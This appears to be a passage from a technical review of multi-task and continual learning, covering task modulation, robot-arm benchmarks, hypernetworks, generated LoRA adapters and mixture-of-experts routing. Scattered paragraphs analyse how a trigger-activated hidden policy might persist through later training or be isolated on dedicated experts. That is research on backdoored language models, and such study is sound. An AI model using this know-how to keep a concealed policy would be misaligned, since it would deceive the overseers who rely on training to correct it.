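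Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks one after another, with a penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The networks kept much more of what they had learned than without the penalty, but most units took part about equally in the two tasks that require judging different features. The separate groups of units that form when the tasks are mixed during training were almost absent.

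### What joint training separates and what it shares

Joint training in these networks tended to separate the steps on which tasks conflict and share the steps they have in common. The gradients may explain this. If two tasks both need to remember a direction, their gradients for the units that store it mostly agree, and one set of units can serve both. If they need opposite responses to the same stimulus, their gradients cancel unless the cue sends the stimulus through different units or different directions of activity. This explanation is only an interpretation, because none of these studies measured the gradients. Tasks can also separate without conflict. The two tasks that Saha and colleagues compared had separate units in softplus networks because they had nothing in common.

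*Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2023) describes a comparison of recurrent networks trained on different tasks. The networks developed task-specific activity when the same stimulus needed different responses in different contexts. When the tasks didn't require this, the activity remained random and unstructured.

The brain also reuses parts of tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, recorded neurons in two monkeys that switched between sorting stimuli by colour and by shape. A decoder trained to read the colour category from prefrontal activity in one of the two colour tasks also worked in the other, although the tasks required different eye movements. Information about the irrelevant feature was weaker, and the other brain regions shared the colour signal between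 these tasks less or not at all.

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, used reward to train each of 20 recurrent networks on five kinds of choice between goods, with a rule cue for each kind. They found similar reuse. In every task, the two largest patterns of variation in activity followed the value of the chosen option and the choice itself. A third pattern became important only when there were three options.

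In most of these experiments, researchers built the tasks from a small set of common parts, such as remembering, reversing and comparing. Driscoll and colleagues suspect this is why their networks became modular. Tasks that overlap less regularly may not divide as neatly into shared and separate parts.

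## Task embeddings that scale shared features: robot manipulation

The recurrent networks in the previous section received the task cue as an added input, and training had to turn it into a gate. Feature-wise modulation builds the multiplication into the network. A small network takes the task embedding z, a learned vector that stands for the task, and outputs one scale and one shift for every feature in a shared layer:

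h′ = scale(z) × h + shift(z)

Here h is the layer's list of feature values. The best-known version is FiLM, which Perez and colleagues published in 2017 for visual reasoning.

The shift adds a constant to each feature, as an appended label does. The new part is the scale, which multiplies the feature, as the label had to multiply the weight in the first section's toy problem, where the answer is x in context A and −x in context B.

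Modulation needs few parameters. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,000 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 biases, or 1,001,000 parameters, so fifty tasks with separate layers would need about 50 million. If the tasks share one layer, each needs only 1,000 scales and 1,000 shifts. Fifty tasks then add 100,000 parameters, about a tenth as many as the shared layer has.

A network that computes the scales and shifts from the embedding can need even fewer parameters. A linear map from a 64-number embedding to 2,000 scales and shifts has 64 × 2,000 weights and 2,000 biases, or 130,000 parameters, and each task adds only 64 more. With 68 tasks or more, this takes fewer parameters than storing the scales and shifts directly.

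A task embedding can strengthen, weaken, reverse or turn off a shared feature, but it cannot add one that the shared weights do not compute. Hypernetworks that generate whole weight matrices avoid this restriction, but they must output many more values for each task.

### How a scale changes the gradient

A scale of 0 switches a feature off for one task, as the random gates of Masse and colleagues did. A scale of 1 leaves it alone, and a scale of 0.3 keeps a weak version of it. The scale also affects learning. If δᵢ is the error that comes back to the modulated feature i, and xⱼ is the j-th input to the layer, the gradient for the shared weight between them is

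scaleᵢ × δᵢ × xⱼ

For the same error, a task that scales a feature by 0.1 therefore changes the weights into that feature a tenth as much.

Two tasks conflict when the inner product of their gradients is negative. This inner product is a sum over features, and each feature's contribution is multiplied by both tasks' scales for that feature. Suppose feature 1 contributes +1 and feature 2 contributes −2, so the total is −1 and the tasks conflict. If only one task scales feature 2 by 0.2 and all other scales are 1, the total becomes 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the tasks no longer conflict. In a real network the scales also change the errors, so the inner product doesn't change this simply.

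In the toy problem, scaling by 1 in context A and −1 in context B removes the conflict. The predictions are then wx and −wx, and the gradient on the shared weight w is −2(1 − w) in both contexts.

### Measurements on photographs of faces

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Modulation Module for Multi-task Learning with Applications in Image Retrieval*, using networks that compare photographs of faces. Each task was one attribute, such as smiling or looking young. The network turned each photograph into a list of numbers and was meant to place photographs that matched on the attribute close together. In the test, it had to place a reference photograph nearer to the matching one of two candidates, so guessing would score 50%. Two photographs can match on one attribute and differ on another, and training on those two tasks then pushes the shared weights in different directions.

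Their module scaled each channel (one feature computed across the whole image) separately for each task, without shifting it. They recorded the share of training batches in which the gradients of two tasks had a positive inner product. For smiling and looking young, this share was 22.1% in a fully shared network and 50.6% with modulation. For smiling and an open mouth, which are more closely related, it rose from 43.7% to 52.8%. Unrelated gradients would have a positive inner product about half the time, so modulation seems to have removed most of the conflict between the tasks' gradients without aligning them.

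Modulation also improved accuracy. On the "looking young" task, the network scored 74.7% when it shared all its weights with the smiling task, 84.9% when it trained on that task alone, and 86.2% when it shared modulated weights with two other tasks. With 20 attributes, the fully shared network averaged 69.4%. Twenty separate networks averaged 84.6% but needed 51 million extra parameters. Modulation averaged 84.9% and added only about 10,000 parameters to a base of 3 million. The modulated layers had 128, 128 and 256 channels, so each task needed 512 scales.

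Conflicting gradients explain only part of the gap. The fully shared network also received no task label, so it had to use the same distance between two photographs for all 20 attributes. Networks that got the label through a separate output branch for each attribute averaged 83.7% with 1.3 million extra parameters and 75.5% with 128,000. Modulation's clearest advantage is therefore reaching the same accuracy with far fewer parameters.

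Zhao and colleagues also took the shared weights from the network with the larger branches, froze them, and trained only the scales. Accuracy was 76.3%, more than eight points lower than with joint training, so the shared weights had to adapt to modulation.

### Fifty tasks for one robot arm

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and putting a peg in a hole. Researchers train a network on all 50 (MT50) or on ten of them (MT10) and report the success rate averaged over tasks. The network receives 39 numbers, which include the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal, and outputs four that move the arm and the gripper. The layout of the 39 numbers is the same in every task, so researchers add a label, which is a list of ten or 50 numbers with a 1 in the position of the current task and 0 elsewhere.

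The methods compared here build on soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with two kinds of network. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow.

Results from different papers are difficult to compare because the benchmark's reward functions changed. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that researchers had compared results across the old and new versions. In the pick-and-place task, the old rewards reach about 1,200 per step at success. The new rewards lie between 0 and 10 in every task, so the totals are more similar across tasks.

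**Gradient surgery** changes the gradients and leaves the network as it is. When the gradients of tasks i and j conflict, Yu and colleagues replace the first with

gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

and repeat this for every other task in random order. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (0, 1), and a small step against it lowers the second task's loss but does nothing for the first. Surgery turns the gradients into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.5, 1.5). A step against this sum lowers the second task's loss as much as before and lowers the first task's loss too.

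**Soft modularization** (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*) divides each layer into several modules. A second network, the router, sets how strongly each module feeds each module in the next layer. These strengths are positive and add up to 1 for each receiving module, so a strength near zero acts as a soft gate on a whole group of units. The router multiplies features of the robot's current state by features of the task label, which is a form of feature-wise modulation. After training, similar tasks such as opening and closing a drawer had similar routes. Hard routing, which picks one module per layer, reached 29.1% on MT50 with varying goals, compared with 61.0% for the soft version. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the randomness that discrete choices add to reinforcement learning.

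**The mixture of orthogonal experts** (Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo, 2023, *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts*) passes the robot's state through several parallel networks, called experts, using four for MT10 and six for MT50. Each expert outputs a vector. The Gram-Schmidt procedure then removes from each vector the parts that point along the earlier ones. For example, if two experts output (2, 0) and (1, 1), the second becomes (0, 1). A small network turns the task label into one weight per expert, and the weighted sum of the vectors goes to the output layer. Two tasks can rely on the same expert, and the method gave similar weights to opening a door and opening a window. Every expert runs for every task, whereas the routers in language models usually pick a few.

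**T3S** (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the three architectures to plain feature scaling. A hypernetwork uses the task label to produce the weights of a small mask generator, which takes the shared features and outputs a scale between 0 and 1 for each. The scales therefore depend on what the arm is doing as well as on the task. T3S also has a scheduler that collects more experience on tasks with low success rates or slow progress.

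### Success rates

The table gives success rates in per cent, with goals that vary from one attempt to the next. Figures are comparable within a column but only loosely between columns. Hendawy and colleagues used the newer rewards and took the figures for other methods from a 2022 paper by Sun and colleagues. That paper introduced PaCo, which builds each task's network as a weighted mix of shared parameter sets. The T3S experiments used three runs per method, with an unspecified reward version. CAGrad is a later method related to gradient surgery.

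| Method | Hendawy and colleagues, MT10, 20 million steps | Hendawy and colleagues, MT50, budget unclear | T3S experiments, MT10, 15 million steps | T3S experiments, MT50, 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per task | 61.9 | – | – | – |
| One network, label as input | 62.9 | 49.3 | 36 | 25 |
| One network, label and separate output layers | – | – | 61 | 29 |
| FiLM | 58.3 | 36.5 | – | – |
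| Gradient surgery | 61.7 | – | – | – |
| CAGrad | – | – | 75 | 67 |
| Soft modularization | 63.0 | – | 64 | 62 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 57.3 | – | – |
| Mixture of orthogonal experts | 88.7 | 72.9 | – | – |
| T3S | – | – | 80 | 65 |

The budget in the second column is unclear. Hendawy and colleagues give 20 million steps in the main text, but McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, read the appendix as giving 100 million.

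FiLM did no better than appending the task label to the input. On MT10 the difference is within the variation between runs, and on MT50 FiLM scored about 13 points lower, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The results on faces are consistent with this, because the shared network there had no label. Once a network has the label as an input, scaling its features by task may add little. Soft modularization and T3S also make their scales depend on the robot's state. When Yang and colleagues removed the state from the router's input, success fell sharply, though they removed their method for balancing the tasks at the same time.

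On MT10, one shared network given a task label did about as well as ten separate networks after the same total number of training steps. Halfway through training, the shared network was ahead, with a success rate of 61.6% compared with 48.0%. Separate networks can still do better with more data. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, they reached 78.5%, compared with 71.8% for soft modularization, which had far fewer training examples.

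Part of the gain from T3S comes from its scheduler. Without it, success on MT10 fell from 80% to 72%. On a version of MT10 with fixed goals, adding the scheduler to soft modularization raised its success rate from 67% to 79%. T3S reached 95% there, so its masks probably help as well. The comparison included no methods newer than 2021 and left out the mixture of orthogonal experts.

Rankings also depend on who runs the experiments. For *Meta-World+*, McLean and colleagues ran several of these methods in the same code with ten random seeds. On the newer rewards, soft modularization reached 84.9% on MT10 and 65.8% on MT50, and the orthogonal experts reached 83.2% and 65.3%, so the 26-point gap on MT10 in the table disappeared. On the older rewards, the orthogonal experts fell to 61.4% on MT10, and PaCo from 73.6% to 26.2%.

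Gradient surgery and soft modularization performed best on MT10 in these runs. But McLean and colleagues could not reproduce the original gradient surgery results, probably because the version of Meta-World used for them no longer exists. The gain of more than 30 points that Yu and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning therefore lacks independent confirmation.

### Architecture or size

Most of these architectures also have more parameters than the plain networks they are compared with. In the scaling study, McLean and colleagues took a plain network with three hidden layers, the task label as an input and a separate output layer for each task. They widened it to roughly match the parameter count of each of soft modularization, PaCo and the orthogonal experts. It matched or beat all three after 20 million steps on MT10 and 100 million on MT50. Widening it further helped, with diminishing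 returns.

Most of the benefit of wider networks came from the critic. When the actor and critic both started at 1,024 units wide, narrowing the actor to 400 or 200 units made little difference, but narrowing the critic to those widths lowered success substantially. The critic has to estimate future reward for every task, so it may be where the tasks compete most for capacity.

Yang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2020, on MT50 with fixed goals. Soft modularization reached 60.0%, while a plain network with 4.2 times as many parameters reached 50.3%. Plain networks improved from 35.5% to about 50% as they grew and then levelled off, even though they trained for 100 million steps and soft modularization for 50 million.

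The reward version may explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used the older rewards, which differ widely in size from task to task, so the tasks with the largest rewards can dominate the critic's training, much as larger gradients do in Yu and colleagues' account. The scaling study used the newer rewards, which reduce the imbalance. In the *Meta-World+* runs on MT50, soft modularization and gradient surgery also had a much smaller lead under the newer rewards. No one has tested this explanation directly by widening plain networks under both sets of rewards.

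Architecture still has some effect at a fixed size. Hendawy and colleagues found that their experts learned faster and reached a clearly higher success rate on MT50 with Gram-Schmidt, which adds no trainable parameters, than without it. In a separate set of maze tasks, four orthogonal experts did about as well as eight ordinary ones. On MT50, however, a plain network of the same size did at least as well as the orthogonal experts, so one network seems to need neither experts nor orthogonality to hold these 50 policies.

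This matters for a hidden policy because ordinary training supplies no router or mask for a trigger. The trigger arrives as part of the input, much as the task label does in the plain network. But the plain network also had a separate output layer for each task, which a hidden policy would not have. In the smaller networks of the T3S experiments, these layers raised success on MT10 from 36% to 61%.

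McLean and colleagues also note that Meta-World tasks are more alike than those in many other sets, such as collections of different video games, and that their networks received exact positions instead of camera images. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 74.5% success on the 50 tasks from images alone, after 15 million total steps. Its agent uses several expert networks to learn to predict how the environment will change, and success rose with the number of experts. Adding experts also adds parameters, so this result does not separate the effect of architecture from that of size either.

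## Hypernetworks that write the weights for each task

Feature-wise modulation changes how strongly each task uses a set of shared features, but the weights that compute those features stay the same for every task. A hypernetwork instead takes a task embedding as input and generates all the weights of a second network, the target network, which then processes the data.

Von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning with Hypernetworks*, used this design to counter catastrophic forgetting. Each new task gets its own embedding, which training adjusts together with the hypernetwork's weights and the method stores when the task ends. To return to task 3, the user feeds in embedding 3, and the hypernetwork rebuilds the target network for that task. The user therefore has to know which task applies, though the researchers also tried versions that infer it from the input, which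 a later section covers.

### One point to remember for each task

To retain an old task, an ordinary network must still give the right output for every input in that task, which for MNIST means tens of thousands of images. Rehearsal, which continues training on old inputs, can in principle work as well as joint training, but it requires storing those inputs. A hypernetwork only has to preserve one output per old task, the weights it generates from that task's embedding. If those weights do not change, the target network gives the same answers as before on every input.

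Von Oswald and colleagues enforce this with an output regularizer, a penalty on changes in the generated weights. While the hypernetwork learns task k, the loss is

loss = Lₖ(Θ, eₖ) + β/(k − 1) × Σₜ ‖f(eₜ, Θ*) − f(eₜ, Θ + ΔΘ)‖²

Lₖ is the ordinary loss on task k. Θ is the hypernetwork's weights, and f(e, Θ) is the list of target weights it generates from embedding e. The sum runs over the earlier tasks, t = 1 to k − 1. Θ* is a copy of the hypernetwork's weights from just before task k, and β sets the strength of the penalty. ΔΘ is a planned change to Θ, explained below. No term uses data from old tasks, so the method stores only the embeddings and Θ*.

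The two-weight model from the first section shows why this works. It predicts (w + uc)x, where the label c is 1 in context A and 0 in context B, and the correct slopes are 1 in A and −1 in B. This is a tiny hypernetwork because it computes the slope from the label. After training on A, both weights are ½. Without a penalty, training on B then spoils the slope in A.

With the output penalty, the loss during training on B is (1 + w)² + β(1 − w − u)². For any positive β, it reaches zero at w = −1 and u = 2, which is also the solution that joint training finds. If the penalty is instead on the weights themselves, as in synaptic stabilization, and both weights count equally, the loss is (1 + w)² + (w − ½)² + (u − ½)². This is lowest at w = −¼ and u = ½, which gives slopes of ¼ in A and −¼ in B instead of the correct 1 and −1. The output penalty avoids this error because it lets the weights move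 any distance, provided that the slope in A stays the same.

In each training step, the method first works out the change ΔΘ that the optimiser would make to lower the new task's loss alone. It then computes the penalty as if that change had already happened, and takes the real step on the total loss.

In the example, the gradient of B's loss at w = ½ is 3, so a step size of 0.1 gives a planned change of −0.3 in w and none in u. Before this change, the slope in A is 1 and the penalty has no gradient. After it, the slope would be 0.7, and with β = 1 the penalty's gradient would be −0.6 for each weight. The real step includes this gradient and moves w to 0.26 and u to 0.56. Looking ahead therefore reduces the damage from the first step, leaving the slope in A at 0.82 instead of 0.7. Von Oswald and colleagues found that looking ahead raised performance only slightly, probably because the penalty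 acts anyway once the weights have begun to move.

### Generating the weights in chunks

A hypernetwork that outputs every target weight at once is much larger than its target. Von Oswald and colleagues used ResNet-32, an image classifier with 468,540 weights, as a target. A single linear layer from a 32-number embedding to all of those weights would need 32 × 468,540 weights and 468,540 biases, or about 15.5 million parameters.

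The solution is to generate the weights in chunks. The hypernetwork runs once for each chunk, taking as input the task embedding and a chunk embedding that indicates which part of the target network to fill. The chunk embeddings are also trainable, and all tasks share them.

For ResNet-32, each chunk had 7,000 weights, so 67 chunks covered the network. Both embeddings had 32 numbers. The parameters add up as follows:

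- weights from 64 inputs to 7,000 outputs: 448,000
- biases: 7,000
- chunk embeddings, 67 × 32: 2,144
- task embeddings, 6 × 32: 192

The total is 457,336 parameters, which matches the published figure and is about 2% smaller than one target network. Six separate networks would need roughly 2.8 million. Each further task adds 32 numbers to the embeddings. This count leaves out some running averages that the experiment stored for each task, which normalisation layers in ResNet-32 use. Training also needs the copy Θ*, which doubles the memory for the hypernetwork.

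The match implies that this hypernetwork was a single linear layer, which restricts the weights it can generate. A linear layer adds a term computed from the task embedding to one computed from the chunk embedding, so switching from one task to another adds the same 7,000 numbers to every chunk. The six image tasks evidently did not need networks that differed in more complicated ways.

Chandra, Varshney and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Dependency Preserving Hypernetworks*, criticise chunking because the hypernetwork generates each chunk independently, although a network's layers depend on one another. They instead generate the chunks with a recurrent network that carries information from one to the next, and report better results than earlier hypernetworks on several sets of image tasks.

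### Results when the task is known

Von Oswald and colleagues compared their method with others on two versions of MNIST, with the task label supplied. Permuted MNIST used ten shuffles, and split MNIST had five tasks, each requiring the network to tell two digits apart. The hypernetworks never had more parameters than the networks they were compared with. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after the last task.

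| Method | Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | Split MNIST, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 95.96 | 99.12 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 94.75 | 99.09 |
| Generative replay | 97.51 | 99.61 |
| Hypernetwork | 97.57 | 99.79 |
| Replay from a hypernetwork | 97.87 | 99.83 |
| Replay of real stored images | 97.89 | 99.83 |

Generative replay trains a second network to imitate old images and mixes the imitations into the new data. In the fifth row, a hypernetwork generates the weights of that second network, while the classifier is ordinary. The last row is an upper limit, because the classifier could train on the real old images.

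When the label is available, every method is within about three points of that limit, so ten shuffles hardly distinguish them. The differences are clearer with a hundred shuffles. The hypernetwork averaged 96.1% on each task right after learning it and 96.2% after all hundred, so it had no measurable forgetting. Another set of runs in the same paper, with the same target size, gave 95.0%. Synaptic intelligence and generative replay declined gradually over the sequence. Elastic weight consolidation could not learn the later tasks well under a strong penalty and forgot the early ones under a weak penalty, and no strength that von Oswald and colleagues tried brought it close to the hypernetwork.

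Masse and colleagues reached 95.4% on the same benchmark by combining random gating with synaptic intelligence. The two figures are not directly comparable because Masse and colleagues used larger hidden layers and made all tasks share ten output units, while here each task had its own.

Whether the hypernetwork outperformed the learned masks of Serrà and colleagues depended on the size of the target network. With hidden layers of 100 units and ten shuffles, the hypernetwork reached 95.9% and the masks 91.6%. With 2,000 units, the masks reached 98.6% and the hypernetwork 98.1%, although Barry and colleagues could not reproduce the masks' figure. This fits how the methods work, since masks divide the target's units among the tasks and a small network soon runs out of them, while a hypernetwork can use every unit for every task, with different weights each time.

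Von Oswald and colleagues also trained thousands of randomly chosen hypernetworks to measure how accuracy depends on the ratio of the hypernetwork's parameters to its target's. On ten shuffles of MNIST, accuracy stayed roughly constant over a wide range of ratios below 1, then fell more and more steeply. On split MNIST, accuracy remained in the high nineties even at ratios close to 1%, where accuracy on permuted MNIST had clearly dropped. Shuffled images have little in common, so their target networks are harder to compress into one generator.

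On photographs, the results varied with the target network. The first task used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the next five each used ten classes from CIFAR-100. With ResNet-32 as the target, accuracy averaged 82.36% right after training on each task and 82.34% at the end of the sequence. With a smaller convolutional network, it fell from 74.75% to 71.29%, and synaptic intelligence did better at 73.85%.

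Earlier tasks also helped later ones, which is called forward transfer. On the five CIFAR-100 tasks, the smaller network reached about 74% accuracy immediately after learning each task, compared with about 62% for a network trained from scratch each time. Each of these tasks has a tenth as many training images as CIFAR-10, so features learned earlier could help a lot. The transfer was weaker with ResNet-32. Learning later tasks hardly improved accuracy on earlier ones, because the penalty holds old solutions in place.

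### Maps of the embedding space

An embedding can be as short as two numbers, which makes it a point on a plane. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a hypernetwork with embeddings of this size on the five tasks of split MNIST in sequence. They then measured the generated network's accuracy on task 1 and on task 5 at points across the plane.

Accuracy on task 1 was high across a large region of the embedding space, including the stored embeddings of all the later tasks. For example, the weights that the hypernetwork generated for task 4 also separated the two digits of task 1. Accuracy on task 5 was high only near its own embedding. It decreased gradually with distance and was moderate, but better than guessing, at the embeddings of the older tasks.

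Von Oswald and colleagues describe the first map as information transfer and the second as competition in embedding space. The order of training probably explains much of the difference. When the hypernetwork learned task 1, the penalty did not yet constrain the generated weights, so the solution could spread over the plane. By task 5, the penalty fixed the generated weights at four points, and the new solution had to fit between them. Many sets of weights also work for tasks as easy as telling a 0 from a 1, so harder tasks may not show such a large overlap.

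### Interference inside the hypernetwork

Each task has its own target network weights, so tasks cannot interfere directly in the target network. But one hypernetwork generates all of these weights, so tasks can still interfere through it. When von Oswald and colleagues set β, the strength of the penalty, to zero on 100 shuffles, accuracy on old tasks dropped to chance almost immediately. A target network trained directly, without a hypernetwork or any protection, forgot gradually. Without the penalty, the hypernetwork therefore forgets faster than a directly trained network, presumably because a small change in its weights alters all the weights it generates for every old task.

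The penalty has the same kind of trade-off as synaptic stabilization. If β is too low, the hypernetwork forgets, and if it is too high, it learns new tasks less well in the same training time. A wide range of values worked. Chandra and colleagues note that using the same hypernetwork weights to generate the weights for every task can become a bottleneck when there are many tasks. They loosen the penalty by multiplying each generated weight's term by its importance to the old task, measured as in elastic weight consolidation. The hypernetwork then has to reproduce the important target weights closely, but the others can drift.

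The penalty also takes longer to compute as tasks accumulate, because every training step regenerates the weights for all the old tasks. Over 26 tasks, that adds up to 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 regenerations for each step of the training schedule. Checking only a random sample of old tasks takes much less computation. With 250 shuffles and at most 32 old tasks checked per step, von Oswald and colleagues measured 95.5% accuracy immediately after each task and 94.2% at the end.

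In *Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration*, Auddy, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023) reduced the sample to a single old task, which brings the 325 down to 25. Their hypernetwork learned sequences of 7 to 26 movements from recorded demonstrations. On a sequence of nine real robot-arm tasks, the single-task penalty did as well as the full one. For each movement, the hypernetwork generated one network that predicts the motion and another that guarantees the motion ends at the goal. The guarantee also reduced forgetting, especially in small chunked hypernetworks, perhaps because small errors in the generated weights have less effect on a movement that always ends at its goal.

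All of these methods require a marked boundary between tasks, where they store the embedding and copy the hypernetwork. Ordinary language model training has neither these boundaries nor an output penalty. If a hidden policy's trigger never appears in later training, the policy is like an old task with β = 0, and nothing in the loss preserves it. How long it lasts then depends on how much the weights it shares with the visible policy change during later training.

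### Generating adapters for language models

A large language model has too many weights for a hypernetwork to generate them all, so researchers have it generate small additions to a frozen model instead. The first such additions were adapters, small trainable modules between the layers of a pre-trained model. An adapter compresses a layer's activity into a short list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size and adds it back. Giving each task its own adapters prevents interference between tasks, but training on one task then doesn't improve performance on the others.

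*Parameter-efficient Multi-task Fine-tuning for Transformers via Shared Hypernetworks* (Karimi Mahabadi, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) generates adapters from task embeddings with a hypernetwork that all tasks share. The same hypernetwork serves every layer, taking a layer embedding and a position embedding as extra inputs, which work like chunk embeddings. It also generates scales and shifts for the normalisation inside the adapters, as feature-wise modulation does.

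They tested it on eight language tasks with T5, a model of 222 million parameters. The table gives the average of all the scores, which mix accuracies with other measures, and the results on four tasks. In RTE and MNLI the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing. RTE and CoLA each have fewer than 10,000 examples, and MNLI and QQP have many more.

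| Method | Trained parameters per task | Average | RTE | CoLA | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one model per task | 100% | 84.67 | 67.39 | 54.85 | 91.46 | 86.49 |
| Separate adapters per task | 0.87% | 84.88 | 68.84 | 59.49 | 90.94 | 86.38 |
| Full fine-tuning, one model for all tasks | 12.5% | 85.47 | 75.36 | 54.88 | 91.13 | 85.66 |
| Separate adapters, shared normalisation | 0.82% | 85.83 | 70.29 | 61.53 | 90.47 | 86.09 |
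| Adapters from a shared hypernetwork | 0.29% | 86.48 | 75.36 | 63.73 | 90.28 | 85.74 |

The hypernetwork had the best average in this comparison and trained the fewest parameters. Compared with a model fully fine-tuned on each task alone, it gained on the small tasks but lost 1.2 points on QQP and 0.8 on MNLI, which had plenty of data. These losses reflect modest interference between tasks. One full model trained on all the tasks lost about as much on MNLI but only 0.3 points on QQP.

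Much of the hypernetwork's lead over separate adapters rests on little evidence. About 70% of its lead in the average score comes from one task, RTE. The RTE scores are consistent with a test set of 138 examples, so its five-point advantage there amounts to seven more correct answers. The evidence for the saving in parameters is stronger.

A task embedding exists only for tasks used in training. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) replaces the embedding with a written description of the task. The first training stage trains the main model on many tasks, with each description placed next to the input. The second trains a hypernetwork to generate adapters from the description alone, so it can produce them for tasks it has never trained on.

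### Low-rank updates from a text

More recent systems generate low-rank updates, known as LoRA. For a frozen weight matrix W, the model uses

W + BA

where A has r rows, B has r columns, and r is small. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while with r = 8 the two factors together have 65,536. Ordinarily, training on examples sets A and B. In Text-to-LoRA, from 2025, a hypernetwork outputs them for every chosen layer from a description of the task, and *PRISP* (2026) presents this as adaptation without any gradient steps on the new task.

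Later hypernetworks take other kinds of text as input. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) turns a document into an update, so the model can use the document without having it in the prompt. *Parametric Skills* (2026) does the same with written instructions for software engineering. A frozen encoder turns the instructions into a vector, and the hypernetwork turns the vector into A and B. During training, the error passes back through the generated update but adjusts only the hypernetwork, so the language model's own weights stay fixed. *vSFT* (2026) uses a generated update to let an agent, a model that acts over many steps, change its weights in response to a supervisor's spoken or written feedback.

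The designs differ in how they turn one text into weights for many layers. According to *LatentSkill* (2026), Text-to-LoRA uses one shared network with inputs that identify the layer and the module, and does not explicitly model how the layers interact. Chandra and colleagues raised a similar objection to chunking. The older Generative Adapter has a separate generator for each layer, which makes covering many layers resource-intensive. *MoEGen* (2026) stores a pool of short codes, and for each input a router picks a few of them to feed one shared hypernetwork, so the pool can grow without a full update for every code.

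Generated updates also differ from trained ones in their geometry. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared updates that Doc-to-LoRA and a similar system, SHINE, generated for different documents with updates from direct fine-tuning on those documents. The fine-tuned updates were nearly at right angles to one another. The generated updates pointed in much more similar directions, and each concentrated its effect in fewer directions. This difference does not by itself imply a difference in accuracy on any one document.

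The direction of the updates matters when a model has to hold several documents at once. Updates at right angles to each other, like the weight changes from reinforcement learning that Zhu and colleagues measured, can be added with little interference. Updates that point the same way interfere more, and one shared hypernetwork with one final layer probably produces updates like this. Yang, Kang and their co-workers merged the hypernetwork's internal vectors for the documents and generated a single update from the result. This consistently worked better than merging the finished updates, and the combined update was no larger than the update for one document.

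## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts language models

A hypernetwork generates new weights for each task. A mixture-of-experts model instead stores many parallel sub-networks, called experts, as the orthogonal-experts robot policy did, but runs only a few of them on each piece of text. Developers use this design mainly to save computation, because the model can have far more weights than it uses at any moment. The design could also keep policies separate if each ran on its own experts.

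### How the layer works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to that list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Most layers have two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with E experts and a router, which is usually a single matrix. For a token with the list x, the layer works as follows:

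1. The router multiplies x by its matrix, which gives one score hᵢ for each expert.
2. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ).
3. The layer selects the k experts with the largest weights.
4. Only those experts run, and the layer outputs y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts.

Suppose there are four experts, k is 2, and the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The weights are then 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so experts 1 and 2 run. If expert 1 outputs (1, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 2), the layer adds 0.64 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 2) = (0.64, 0.48) to the residual stream. Some models rescale the selected weights to add up to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27.

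Real layers have more experts. OLMoE, a small model with openly published training data, runs 8 of 64 for each token, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of 32.

### Why experts could isolate a policy, and why they need not

In the example, experts 3 and 4 receive no gradient from this token, like the units that Masse and colleagues silenced, so they keep what they learned from other tokens. Here, though, the router computes the gate from the token, so it needs no task label.

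A trigger phrase could in principle control this gate. If the phrase changes the residual stream of later tokens, it also changes their router scores. In the example, expert 4 would replace expert 2 if the trigger raised expert 4's score by more than 2 and left the other scores unchanged. Training on those tokens would then not update expert 2.

A policy usually covers many tokens, and the router chooses experts again for each one. If it chose 8 of 64 experts at random each time, the chance that a given expert stayed unused for 50 tokens would be 0.875⁵⁰, or about 0.1%. A policy therefore stays within a few experts only if the router keeps sending its tokens there.

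All tokens also share the rest of the network, including the attention weights, the residual stream and the router. When the softmax covers all the experts, training on a token changes the router's parameters even for experts that did not run, because raising their scores would lower the gate values of the selected experts.

Training also discourages idle experts. Routers tend to collapse onto a few favourites, so developers often add a load-balancing loss. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, use a common version:

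L = E × Σₑ pₑzₑ

Here pₑ is the average weight the router gives expert e in a batch, and zₑ is the share of tokens the expert receives. With four experts and one running per token, L is 1 if they share the tokens equally and 4 if one expert gets everything. This loss pushes the router away from busy experts and towards idle ones. An expert reserved for a rare trigger would be idle most of the time, so the router would tend to send it ordinary tokens too.

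### Routing by task label

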